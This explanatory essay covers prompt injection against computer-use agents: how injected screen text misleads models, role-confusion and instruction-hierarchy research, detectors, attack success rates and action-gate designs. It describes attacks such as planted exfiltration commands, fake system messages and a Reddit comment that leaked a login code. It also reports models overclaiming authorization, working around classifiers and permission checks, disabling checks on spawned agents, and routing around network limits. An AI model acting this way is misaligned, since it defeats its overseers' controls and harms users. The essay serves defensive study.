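Text in an app can gain authority when the user delegates it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every action an agent takes must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user says "follow this recipe", the recipe's steps count as authorized within the scope of that request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an established mechanism for this, *endorsement*, in which a system treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The one-way rule allows delegation because it holds the user's inputs fixed, and a delegation is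 a new input from the user. A page's own claim that the user has delegated authority to it is not a user input, so it doesn't raise the page's status.

The scope can be narrow. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer gives a shop's assistant a customer's written preferences and tells it to use them only for style. The preferences ask for a polite closing phrase and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should use the phrase but refuse the discount.

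Most users do not spell out the scope of delegation, and some do not mention delegation at all. OpenAI accepts that asking a coding agent to add a feature implicitly tells it to follow the project's README, a file of notes for people working on the code. It asks the model to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. An instruction file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

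Information and permission are hardest to separate when a user asks an agent to follow a page, because the user may not know what is on it. OpenAI describes a user who asks an agent to apply new security procedures from the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The user did ask the agent to follow the page, and the task does involve changing security settings. OpenAI wants the model to notice that the steps are odd and ask for confirmation before making any changes.

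A model might not notice, so it is safer if the delegation covers the choice of steps but does not change the policy flags. The agent can follow the wiki on which settings to change, but the flag for changing account permissions stays at "needs confirmation" because nothing the user said altered it. OpenAI already lists permission changes among the actions that an agent should always confirm with the user immediately beforehand. The user then sees the specific change, which they had not seen when they pointed the agent to the page.

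When no flag covers a step, the model still has to judge what the user meant. Hossen's loose request to complete any pending setup tasks left that judgment to the agents and gave them no clear reason to reject the outside address that the page supplied.

### Useful work depends on what the screen says

The one-way rule does not require an agent to ignore what it reads, since the agent needs that information to do its job. The information can determine which action the agent chooses, but only from among the actions it has permission to take.

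One of OpenAI's examples shows why it helps to distinguish information from permission even when a page makes no claim about permission. A user gives an agent their income and social security number and asks whether they qualify for a tax credit. A page in the search results recommends checking at a web address that contains both numbers. The recommendation is information, and might even be good advice, but opening the address would send the user's private details to a stranger, which needs separate permission. OpenAI tells developers to treat visiting such an address as transmitting the data, and to confirm with the user first unless they have already given specific consent.

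Bad information can still do damage inside the permitted range. Qu and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that misjudges a product because of carefully written reviews. The agent has mistaken nothing for a command and may buy exactly the kind of item the user asked for, at a permitted price. They propose a separate requirement, *judgment integrity*. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on a user's request *q* after reading data *d*, and let δ be added text that does not affect the right answer. The decision should then stay the same:

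J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Judgment integrity is a much stronger requirement than the one-way rule. A harness can check its own flags, but to check for judgment integrity it would have to identify which text is irrelevant to the right answer, and that is often what the user wanted the agent to work out. Among the defences Qu and colleagues examined, those that strictly control an agent's commands do not provide judgment integrity. The one-way rule does not provide it either.

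Conditional instructions are less clear-cut, because the user sets the condition but the app can determine whether it is met. Suppose the user tells the agent to pay an invoice if the supplier's site marks it as overdue. A harness that changed the payment flag to "allowed" when the word "overdue" appeared would break the one-way rule. To keep to the rule, the harness could fix the flag at the start, for example by allowing one payment to this supplier up to a set limit, and let the model judge whether the invoice is overdue. A false notice could then cause an early payment, but not one above the limit or to anyone else. OpenAI's guidance avoids even this risk by requiring confirmation for every payment, though some users will then have to confirm a payment they thought they had already approved.

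## Why do models sometimes obey screen text anyway?

A harness can store the user's answers and the app's screenshots separately, but the model receives both in one long sequence. Training teaches the model to treat some parts as instructions and others as information, but nothing in its design enforces that distinction.

### One sequence with markers in it

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words, though images are converted to tokens too. By an agent's tenth click, the sequence may contain the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output and several screenshots. Software separates these with role markers, which are special tokens that label the text between them as coming from, say, the user or a tool.

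In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the markers as a formatting trick that developers later relied on for security. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a model given a sum might write another sum instead of the answer. People worked around this by typing labels for a user and an assistant, as in a play script. Developers later replaced the typed labels with markers that only software can insert, and trained models to act on the user's text and to treat a tool's output as information.

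A marker is one more token in the sequence, so it cannot stop the model from acting on the text that follows it. Training determines how strongly it influences the model. The labels can also be less distinct than expected. In Anthropic's developer API, the harness returns each screenshot inside a "user" message, and only an inner label identifies it as a tool result.

Models sometimes obey screen text because they use how text reads, as well as its position in the input, to identify system messages. A web page can display a perfect copy of a system notice, but the harness delivers that copy inside a screenshot, never in the position of a real system message. A model that used only position would never confuse the two.

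A model that always knew where its text came from would still have to interpret it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that no message is inherently an instruction or data. In its example, a tool returns an email to an agent whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organization. The email is only information in one context, but in another the same words imply a directive to share those details. A filter cannot simply delete the instructions from observed content, because which words are instructions depends on the rest of the sequence.

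### How a model infers who is speaking

Earlier experiments had shown that swapping instructions between roles often left a model's output unchanged. The model might have misidentified the source, or identified it correctly but failed to apply the ranking of roles. Ye and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out which.

Researchers took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five role markers in turn, including those for the user, the tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from the model's internal activity at each token. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only how the markers affected that activity.

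The researchers first applied a probe to a short conversation about gardening in which the model had reasoned privately before answering. With the correct markers in place, the probe's average estimate of the probability that the reasoning text was reasoning was 85%. The average was 83% when they removed every marker and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers. The style of the text produced the same internal signal as a genuine marker, even when the actual markers contradicted it.

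The test closest to on-screen injection used 200 real conversations and four open models. The researchers moved text written in the style of a user into the tool role, where an agent would normally find a web page. The probes still put the probability that the text was the user's at 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and the probability that it was a tool's at no more than 20%.

To see whether this confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarize web pages that contained a planted command to send away a private file. They kept the command the same but placed it in 212 framings that varied what the page claimed about its source. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by score.

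The score predicted success even among the framings that made the false claim, so the claim alone doesn't explain the link between the score and obedience. In a related test, the researchers planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When they reworded the text to remove the imitation but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, which is fairly direct evidence that style was a cause.

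The probes need access to a model's internal activity, so the study could not apply them to closed commercial models. It tested four models of moderate size, using injected text rather than images of text. Screenshots are probably not immune, since a model has to interpret the words in an image before it can use them, but this is an inference.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can detect that the text came from a tool, in which case the wording hardly matters, or it can detect a familiar kind of attack. They conclude that current models mostly do the latter, which leaves them vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. A model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will also sometimes refuse a legitimate one from its own user.

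That conclusion is somewhat broader than the evidence from four open models supports. Role confusion also cannot be the whole explanation. Hossen's note about an access review imitated neither the user nor the developer, so an agent could have recognized it as page text and still followed it.

### Where the model looks

Pop-ups may work partly by drawing the model's attention. Attention here is a number that measures how strongly one token influences the model's processing of another. In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) mapped which parts of a screenshot influenced Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, when a pop-up covered the screen. They compared runs in which the model chose the pop-up's close icon with runs in which it chose something else, such as the confirm button. The attention patterns were almost identical through about the first 20 of the model's 28 layers and then diverged.

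Strengthening the layers where the patterns diverged made the model worse at resisting pop-ups, but strengthening layers 7 to 18 by a tenth worked much better. For one kind of small pop-up, the share of tests in which the model closed it rose from 20.6% to 65.8%. The average share was 74.8% for pop-ups unrelated to the user's request and 61.1% for those that matched it, which fits Jin and colleagues' finding that attacks work better when they don't interfere with the user's task. Adding a written warning and a prompt to reason step by step raised the average to 99.3%.

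Yan and colleagues counted a success only when the model closed the pop-up. Ignoring the pop-up and clicking elsewhere therefore counts as a failure, and a model that closes every dialog, including those the user needs, would score well. The second problem is less serious because the researchers report almost no loss of accuracy on normal tasks. In longer phone tasks with pop-ups, the method raised the completion rate only from 18.75% to 30.36%. A developer who rents a model over the internet cannot adjust its layers, so the method is for companies that train models.

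### Training a model to rank its sources

Those companies rely mainly on training. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks sources of instructions by priority. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), they trained models to follow lower-priority instructions that fit with higher-priority ones and to ignore those that conflict, including requests for unrelated tasks.

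Tests the following year suggested that models had not learned to follow the ranking reliably. In *Control Illusion* (2025), models obeyed a single formatting or content rule 74.8 to 90.8% of the time. When the system message and the user's request conflicted, GPT-4o followed the system message in only 40.8% of responses and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 16.4%. *IHEval* (2025) added a statement of the priority order to the prompt and found no noticeable improvement.

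These models are old, and training has changed since. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is trained towards those that earn a reward. Each exercise has a simple instruction from a higher role, such as to answer only yes or no, followed by a message from a lower role designed to make the model break it. A short program checks whether the answer followed the higher-role instruction.

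OpenAI kept the exercises simple to avoid three problems. A model may fail a complicated exercise because it cannot carry out the instructions, even if it ranked them correctly. A second language model acting as judge makes mistakes. A model can also learn that refusing everything earns a good score, so no single trick works on every exercise in the dataset.

The company trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on this dataset. On the company's own tests, the model's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between developer and user, and stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer. The share of harmless requests it handled without needless refusal rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on exercises of the same kind. It also resisted injections in tool outputs better on two benchmarks. *IH-Challenge* (2026), the paper on the dataset, reports gains against attacks that were not in the training, including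 fake system messages. However, the model's win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

This is some evidence against the view that models only memorize attacks, since simple exercises about conflicting rules improved resistance to rather different injections. But nobody has published probe results for the retrained model, so it may have learned to track roles better or to spot a wider range of suspicious wording. OpenAI's internal injection test was also static, meaning the attacks did not adapt to the new model.

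Some methods address the confusion between style and role more directly. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* pairs two text-processing instructions, puts one in the system role and the other in the user role, and then swaps them to make a second training example. Each instruction takes priority in only one of the two examples, so the model can't tell from the wording which to follow. However, the training covers only conflicts between system and user, not tool outputs. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists another approach, instructional segment embeddings, which labels every token with its source instead of only marking where a section begins and ends. The model still has to learn to respect the label, but every token keeps its label even in a long web page.

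### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI's account of the training ranks system above developer, developer above user, and user above tool. Under a simple ranking, a model could follow an instruction in a web page as long as nothing higher up conflicted with it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is stricter and requires the model to set aside text without authority, such as words in a screenshot, before it compares any instructions. This difference matters when injected text looks like a helpful step, because it may not conflict with anything the user said.

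The Spec also covers cases where the labels are missing. If a user message contains text that looks pasted in, the model should try to infer where that text starts and stops and treat it as quotation. It should be especially careful when the message is so long that the user may have missed an instruction buried in it. This advice is sensible, but following it requires the model to judge the source of text by its style, and attackers exploit that habit.

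Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude relies less on rules. It aims for Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself and to act well in cases they would not cover. Its list of principals does not include web pages or emails. Anthropic gives more detailed advice on topics such as jailbreaks and tool integrations in supplementary guidelines.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Ye and colleagues think something similar happens with injections.

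Anthropic also trains Claude directly against injections. It places them in simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to comply, even when they look authoritative or urgent. Human specialists keep searching for attacks that still work, because Anthropic finds that they are consistently better than automated systems at inventing new ones. Training on simulated pages should suit a browser agent better than abstract exercises about conflicting rules, but it is unclear how well that training works against attacks unlike those in the simulation.

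### Detectors that scan the screen

A detector, or classifier, is a separate program that checks the content an agent observes for signs of an injection. It can help even when the agent's own model has misjudged the source of that content, as long as the detector doesn't make the same mistake.

Anthropic and Google use their detectors differently. When Anthropic's default scan flags a screenshot or another tool result, it steers Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user before acting on it. Developers can ask Anthropic to switch this off, for instance when no person is available during the task. Google offers a scan for Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models that blocks execution when it finds hidden adversarial instructions in a screenshot. This scan is off by default. Blocking doesn't depend on the judgment of a model that the injected text may already have misled, but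 each false alarm halts the task, whereas a false alarm in Anthropic's design may only add an extra check.

Neither company's developer guide gives error rates for its scan, but papers on research detectors do. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images. The detector measures how much edge sharpness varies across the image, because the injected pages in the paper's data tended to look unusually smooth. It also extracts text from the original image and a copy with altered contrast, then searches that text for patterns such as requests for passwords or orders to override the task.

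SnapGuard caught 66% of the attacks on average and raised false alarms on 9% of the harmless images, or 14% of full screenshots. Its detection rate ranged from 13% to 82% depending on the attack. GPT-4o, when asked to look for injections, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for SnapGuard. The best of five detectors designed for text caught 29% when given words extracted from the screenshots.

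The averages are misleading for on-screen text because three of the eight attacks subtly alter images and contain little or nothing to read. GPT-4o caught at most 4% of those, but 80 to 93% of the five that use text or interface elements. It was slower than SnapGuard but matched or beat it on each of those five, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

A 14% false alarm rate also adds up quickly for an agent that takes a screenshot after nearly every step. If false alarms were independent, a task with ten harmless screens would trigger at least one 78% of the time. If one screenshot in a thousand contained an attack, then out of 100,000 screenshots SnapGuard would catch about 66 of the 100 attacks and flag nearly 14,000 harmless screens. Fewer than one alarm in 200 would be genuine, and people tend to stop reading warnings when so many are useless.

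Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard against existing attacks, not ones designed to evade it. An attacker who knows that a detector looks for smooth images or certain phrases can avoid both. Guo and colleagues' experiment with reviews and comments indicated that text a stranger posts through a legitimate app doesn't have to look unusual.

### Whether a low rate is low enough

Developers say these measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.5, which it has since replaced, that even a 1% attack success rate "represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. An attacker can easily post the same text on thousands of pages, and needs to fool only one agent with access to something valuable. If an agent faced 100 independent attacks, each with a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

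Agents may be usable even if some attacks still succeed against the model. OpenAI appeals to "defense in depth", which means combining several protections so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose 1% of attacks get a model to attempt a harmful action, and the action gate fails to stop one in 20 of those actions. Then only one attack in 2,000 does damage, and the chance of damage from 100 attacks drops to about 5%. Restricting what the agent can reach also limits how bad that damage can be.

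The multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently. A detector built on a similar language model may miss the same cleverly worded text that fools the agent. A disguised payment button can fool both the model and an action gate that relies on the button's label. A low attack success rate is therefore most useful when the next protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment or on what the app displayed.

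## How often do attacks through the screen succeed?

Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, two strong models from the second half of 2026, range from 0% to 8.5%. Earlier the same year, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop 78.6% of the time. The models have improved, but these figures also come from different tests. A rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and which safeguards were on.

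### The 2026 system cards

Developers publish most of these results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. The closest thing to a shared test is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm. It reuses the best entries from the firm's public contests, in which people write injections against leading models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that transferred well from one model to another. The attacks cover 37 scenarios and are meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Depending on the scenario, the agent writes code, calls named tools or operates a graphical desktop.

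OpenAI reports an 8.5% success rate against GPT-6 Astra on a similar set of 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. For all these figures, the attacker had 15 attempts and needed only one to succeed.

The contestants who wrote the attacks could adjust them to the models they were targeting. The benchmark replays a fixed collection of these attacks, so nobody rewrites one when a new model resists it. Anthropic notes that models used in the contests usually score worse because people tailored attacks to them. A model released after the contests has an advantage that it would lose once attackers adapted their attacks to it.

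The safeguards also differ. OpenAI's figure is for a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers but without safeguards specific to prompt injection. When a classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead, so the score partly reflects an older model.

For these reasons, the gap between 8.5% and 2.0% is a poor way to compare the two companies. The drop within each company is better evidence, and both rates fell by more than half from one model to the next. Progress seems to have continued since. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model to date on this benchmark, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

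OpenAI reports even lower attack success rates in its internal tests, where its automated attacker, GPT-Red, writes injections into third-party content. The share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so about one in 500 succeeded. But OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so the test may resemble the training. If each of 15 attempts had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% in Gray Swan's test. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different tasks, but I expect outsiders' attacks to be the better guide to what strangers will try.

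Anthropic recorded no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. VentureBeat had reported a 31% hijacking rate for a browser agent running Opus 4.8, before its safeguards engaged. Safeguards may explain part of the improvement, since the 31% excludes them and the Opus 5 result describes Anthropic's own software. In its Opus 5 card, though, Anthropic does attribute gains in coding, computer use and browser use to the new model. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

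Combining results from different settings can make a desktop agent look much safer than it is. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 against adaptive attackers in several settings, and VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical desktop without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model reasoned at length before acting. Gray Swan's overall figures combine results from coding, tool use and desktops, so they may understate the risk for agents that work only through the screen.

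Some developers have published much less. VentureBeat compared system cards from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of work. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, against known attacks on the connectors that link the model to outside services, and Google gave no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because recent models had almost reached the maximum score.

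### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 87% after 200. Measured rates rise more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark at one, ten and 100 attempts. The Opus 4.6 desktop test allowed up to 200.

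| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The formula would put Opus 4.6 at 86% after only ten attempts, which is more than the attackers achieved in 200.

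The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 50 scenarios and an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every scenario has a 1% rate, 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once in about 63% of them. If one scenario has a 50% rate and the other 49 have a 0% rate, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each will succeed in only one scenario, or 2%. Both cases have the same single-attempt rate, which is a good reason to publish results for several numbers of attempts.

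A failed attempt can also make the next one more likely to succeed, because an attacker who sees why it failed can write a better attack. Jin and colleagues' software revised its attacks on phone agents in this way. A test with a fixed set of attacks cannot measure this effect, and a test with an adaptive attacker measures it only as well as that attacker can learn.

Many real attackers would send one text to many people instead of trying repeatedly against one. Anthropic gives the example of the same email arriving in a thousand inboxes. If the average success rate across those inboxes is 1%, the email would compromise ten agents on average, whether or not the results are independent. If they are independent, the number would usually be close to ten. But because so many people use the same model, the email might instead usually compromise none and occasionally compromise hundreds.

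Safeguards gave only limited protection against a persistent attacker. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 on the desktop was 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without them. These figures are old, and Anthropic has replaced the model several times since, but a safeguard that stops most single attempts can still fail often over 200.

### Attempting a harmful action and completing it

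Academic studies have tested on-screen injection more directly than most system cards, though on older models, and they define success differently. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang added pop-ups to two existing sets of agent tasks, OSWorld for desktop software and VisualWebArena for websites. The agents clicked the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and their task completion rate fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not help much. The study counted a click as a successful attack, so the 86% measures how easily the agents were distracted, not what a real attacker would have gained.

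*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) placed malicious instructions in the visible content of working copies of websites. It has 306 test cases on five platforms, including shopping, email and messaging. Attacks deceived agents with access to the whole computer up to 51% of the time and agents confined to a browser up to 100% of the time, but these are maximums for particular combinations of agent and platform, not typical rates. Warnings in the system prompt brought only limited improvement.

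*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents attempt an attacker's task separately from how often they complete it. The researchers connected a virtual desktop to copies of web services so that text on a website could lead to damage on the user's computer. Most results from the 864 test cases came from runs that started on the page with the injection, so an agent couldn't pass just by failing to find that page. One agent attempted the attacker's task in 92.5% of cases. Completion rates were lower, at 42.9% for an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% for OpenAI's Operator, the most secure agent in the study.

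Agents in 2025 often failed at the attacker's task, as they did at the user's, because they were not very good at operating computers. That limitation mostly no longer protects users. When Liao and colleagues ran tasks from the beginning, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, had the highest completion rate, at 60%. Current models are far more capable, but they also resist injections much better. A current model would therefore probably give in less often than the old attempt rates suggest, but giving in would lead to harm more often than the old completion rates suggest.

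*OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) covers prompt injection, deliberate misuse by the user and mistakes by the model. Its 150 tasks run on OSWorld, and a language model judges whether the agent behaved safely. The agents, which used models such as o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were fairly vulnerable even to fixed injections that weren't tailored to them.

The model's own mistakes also matter for injection tests, because an agent can do harm without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models on computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. With written rules on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The rules did not lower GPT-6 Astra's rate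 of leaking data, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them.

An injection test without a harmless comparison could count some of these mistakes as successful attacks. Hossen's study included one, so its results are easier to attribute to the injected text.

### False system messages and false approvals

The headline rates are little help in judging how well text that poses as a system message or an approval works. Gray Swan's collection pools attacks by many authors, and the pop-up study tested imitation interface elements without comparing them with the same request in ordinary page text. To isolate the effect of the disguise, researchers would have to keep the command and its position on the screen the same and change only who the text appears to come from.

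Ye and colleagues varied the framing of a single command, but their agents read the text of web pages. Nobody has shown that framing matters as much in screenshots.

A model that resists injection in general may still accept false approvals. In Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which did well on Gray Swan's benchmark. The audit covers more than on-screen text, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that developers should report results on false approvals separately.

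A model can also overstate its permissions without an attacker's help. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by claiming more authorization than the user had given. In even rarer cases, the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

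### Released browsers and live websites

Tests of a finished product include protections that tests of the model alone leave out. Anthropic's August 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome used 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new protections and 11.2% with them. Later that year, Anthropic tested the extension against an adaptive attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

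The later rate of 31% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards does not mean that the newer model was worse, because Anthropic had changed the test. Comparing a product's rates over time makes sense only when the attacks and the number of attempts stay the same.

Outside researchers have mostly demonstrated single attacks. In *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), the browser maker Brave described an attack on Comet, a competing browser from Perplexity. A researcher asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page where a comment contained injected instructions. Comet retrieved the user's email address and a one-time login code, then posted both where the attacker could read them. Like the GitHub attack on Operator, the demonstration shows that a stranger's post could cause a serious leak in a product people were using. It gives no success rate, and the account belonged to the researchers.

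Some live websites contain text planted for AI models to read. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers posted online by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were meant to make AI reviewers praise the papers. They targeted models that read documents, not agents that operate a computer, and finding them does not show that they changed any review.

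Estimating the harm to users would also require knowing how often agents encounter attacks, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. Suppose an agent reads 50 pages a day, one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and 2% of those attacks succeed. The agent would encounter about 1.8 attacks a year, with a 3.6% chance that at least one succeeds. Among a million users, about 36,000 would be affected each year. If only one page in a million contained an attack, about 365 would be affected.

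## How can permission settings be kept out of reach of what the agent reads?

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow injected instructions, so whether a payment goes through should not depend on the model judging the screen correctly. The usual solution is for the model to propose an action and for ordinary code in the harness, called the action gate, to determine whether it is carried out.

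### What the gate may read

For each request, the gate identifies the type of action and looks up its policy flag. It then runs the action, asks the user or refuses. Every request must go through this step because, under OpenAI's principle, a model's request to act is not user permission. If the model sends several actions together, OpenAI tells developers to stop before the first one that needs confirmation. If the user declines, the harness must tell the model which actions ran and which did not. Otherwise, the agent may continue as if the refused action had taken place, according to *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor on the agent's host computer.

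The gate needs information to decide, and it cannot trust all of it equally.

| Input | Who controls it | What the gate may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and answers entered in the harness's own window | The user | Loosen or tighten a flag |
| Rules in the harness | The developer | Set the starting flags and their limits |
| The requested action | The model | Classify it |
| Facts the harness checks itself, such as which app is in front | The operating system or browser | Choose which rule applies |
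| Text and labels on the screen | The app and anyone who can post in it | Tighten a flag |
| The model's report that the user approved | The model | Nothing |

The last row is easy to get wrong because the report comes from the user's own agent, which may only be repeating a false claim it read on the screen.

Anthropic applies the same idea to a permission check that is itself partly a language model. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting for Anthropic's coding agent, which works mainly through typed commands. Simple rules allow harmless actions, and a second model, the classifier, reviews the rest. The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the commands Claude wants to run, but removes Claude's explanations and everything its tools returned. Injected text can then reach the classifier only if Claude copies it into a command. When Anthropic left in the explanations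 and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with that material, the classifier caught more of these actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Even with these restrictions, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's words as consent for more than they covered. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes is not permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The tested version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the sample is small. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode by default since August 14, 2026.

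A gate in ordinary code avoids this mistake because it checks only whether an approval for the action is on record. However, it can't interpret a vague request, so the user has to answer questions more often.

### The reference monitor

In computer security, a *reference monitor* is a component that checks every request against a policy. *Causality Laundering* (2026) builds one for agents that call named tools and lists three classical requirements for such monitors. The monitor must run on every access, the software it restrains must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify.

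The first requirement is harder to meet for a computer-use agent than for most programs, because the agent can usually do the same thing in several ways. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to grant someone read access to a code repository. The harness checks changes made through the dialog, but a typed command changes the same setting and bypasses that check. Checking both routes against the same policy still leaves a gap if the agent can get approval in the dialog and use it for the command, since the two may have different default settings.

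Zhu and Wang's solution has the developer list every route to an effect and translate each request into a common description of who is acting, on what, and for which recipient. The gate applies the policy to that description, so the answer is the same whichever route the agent chooses. An approval covers only the route on which the agent obtained it. If the agent switches routes, the approval lapses and the gate checks the request again. Their test version covers 60 routes, with 12 kinds of effect through five interfaces. Their checks caught all 24 faults that they deliberately introduced in its coverage. The guarantee applies only to listed routes, and the method can't discover one that the developer forgot.

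*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident in which agents under test at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, got around limits on their internet access through an overlooked route. The limits blocked direct connections, but the agents could still reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which would make outside requests on their behalf. No attacker was involved, but an injected instruction could exploit the same kind of gap.

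Tampering is a particular worry when the agent controls a whole desktop, because the harness's settings may be a window or a file on that desktop. The developer has to put both off limits. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block changes to the agent's own permission settings. A project that the user downloads may also contain a settings file. Hightower, who writes a newsletter about agent harnesses, reports that Claude Code ignores a project file that switches on auto mode and accepts that setting only from the user's own settings or from an administrator. Otherwise a stranger's project could give the agent more freedom as soon as the user opened it.

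The third requirement favours small gates, and OpenAI's sample programs contain two very small ones. The one that restricts clicks to a single control is about ten lines long and blocks every other action except screenshots, including typing and scrolling. In the second sample, the agent makes a visitor badge, and the gate lets it type only one particular name into one field and press one button, provided the browser is still on the expected page. Even if text on the page completely misled the model, the agent could do no more than make a badge with the correct name.

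A more general gate is longer and harder to check by eye. *Agenra* (2026) proposes a language for writing agents' permissions. The functions in its core program have proofs written in Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer. The proofs concern how the monitor applies its policy, but *Agenra* states that the monitor cannot enforce a rule the developer left out.

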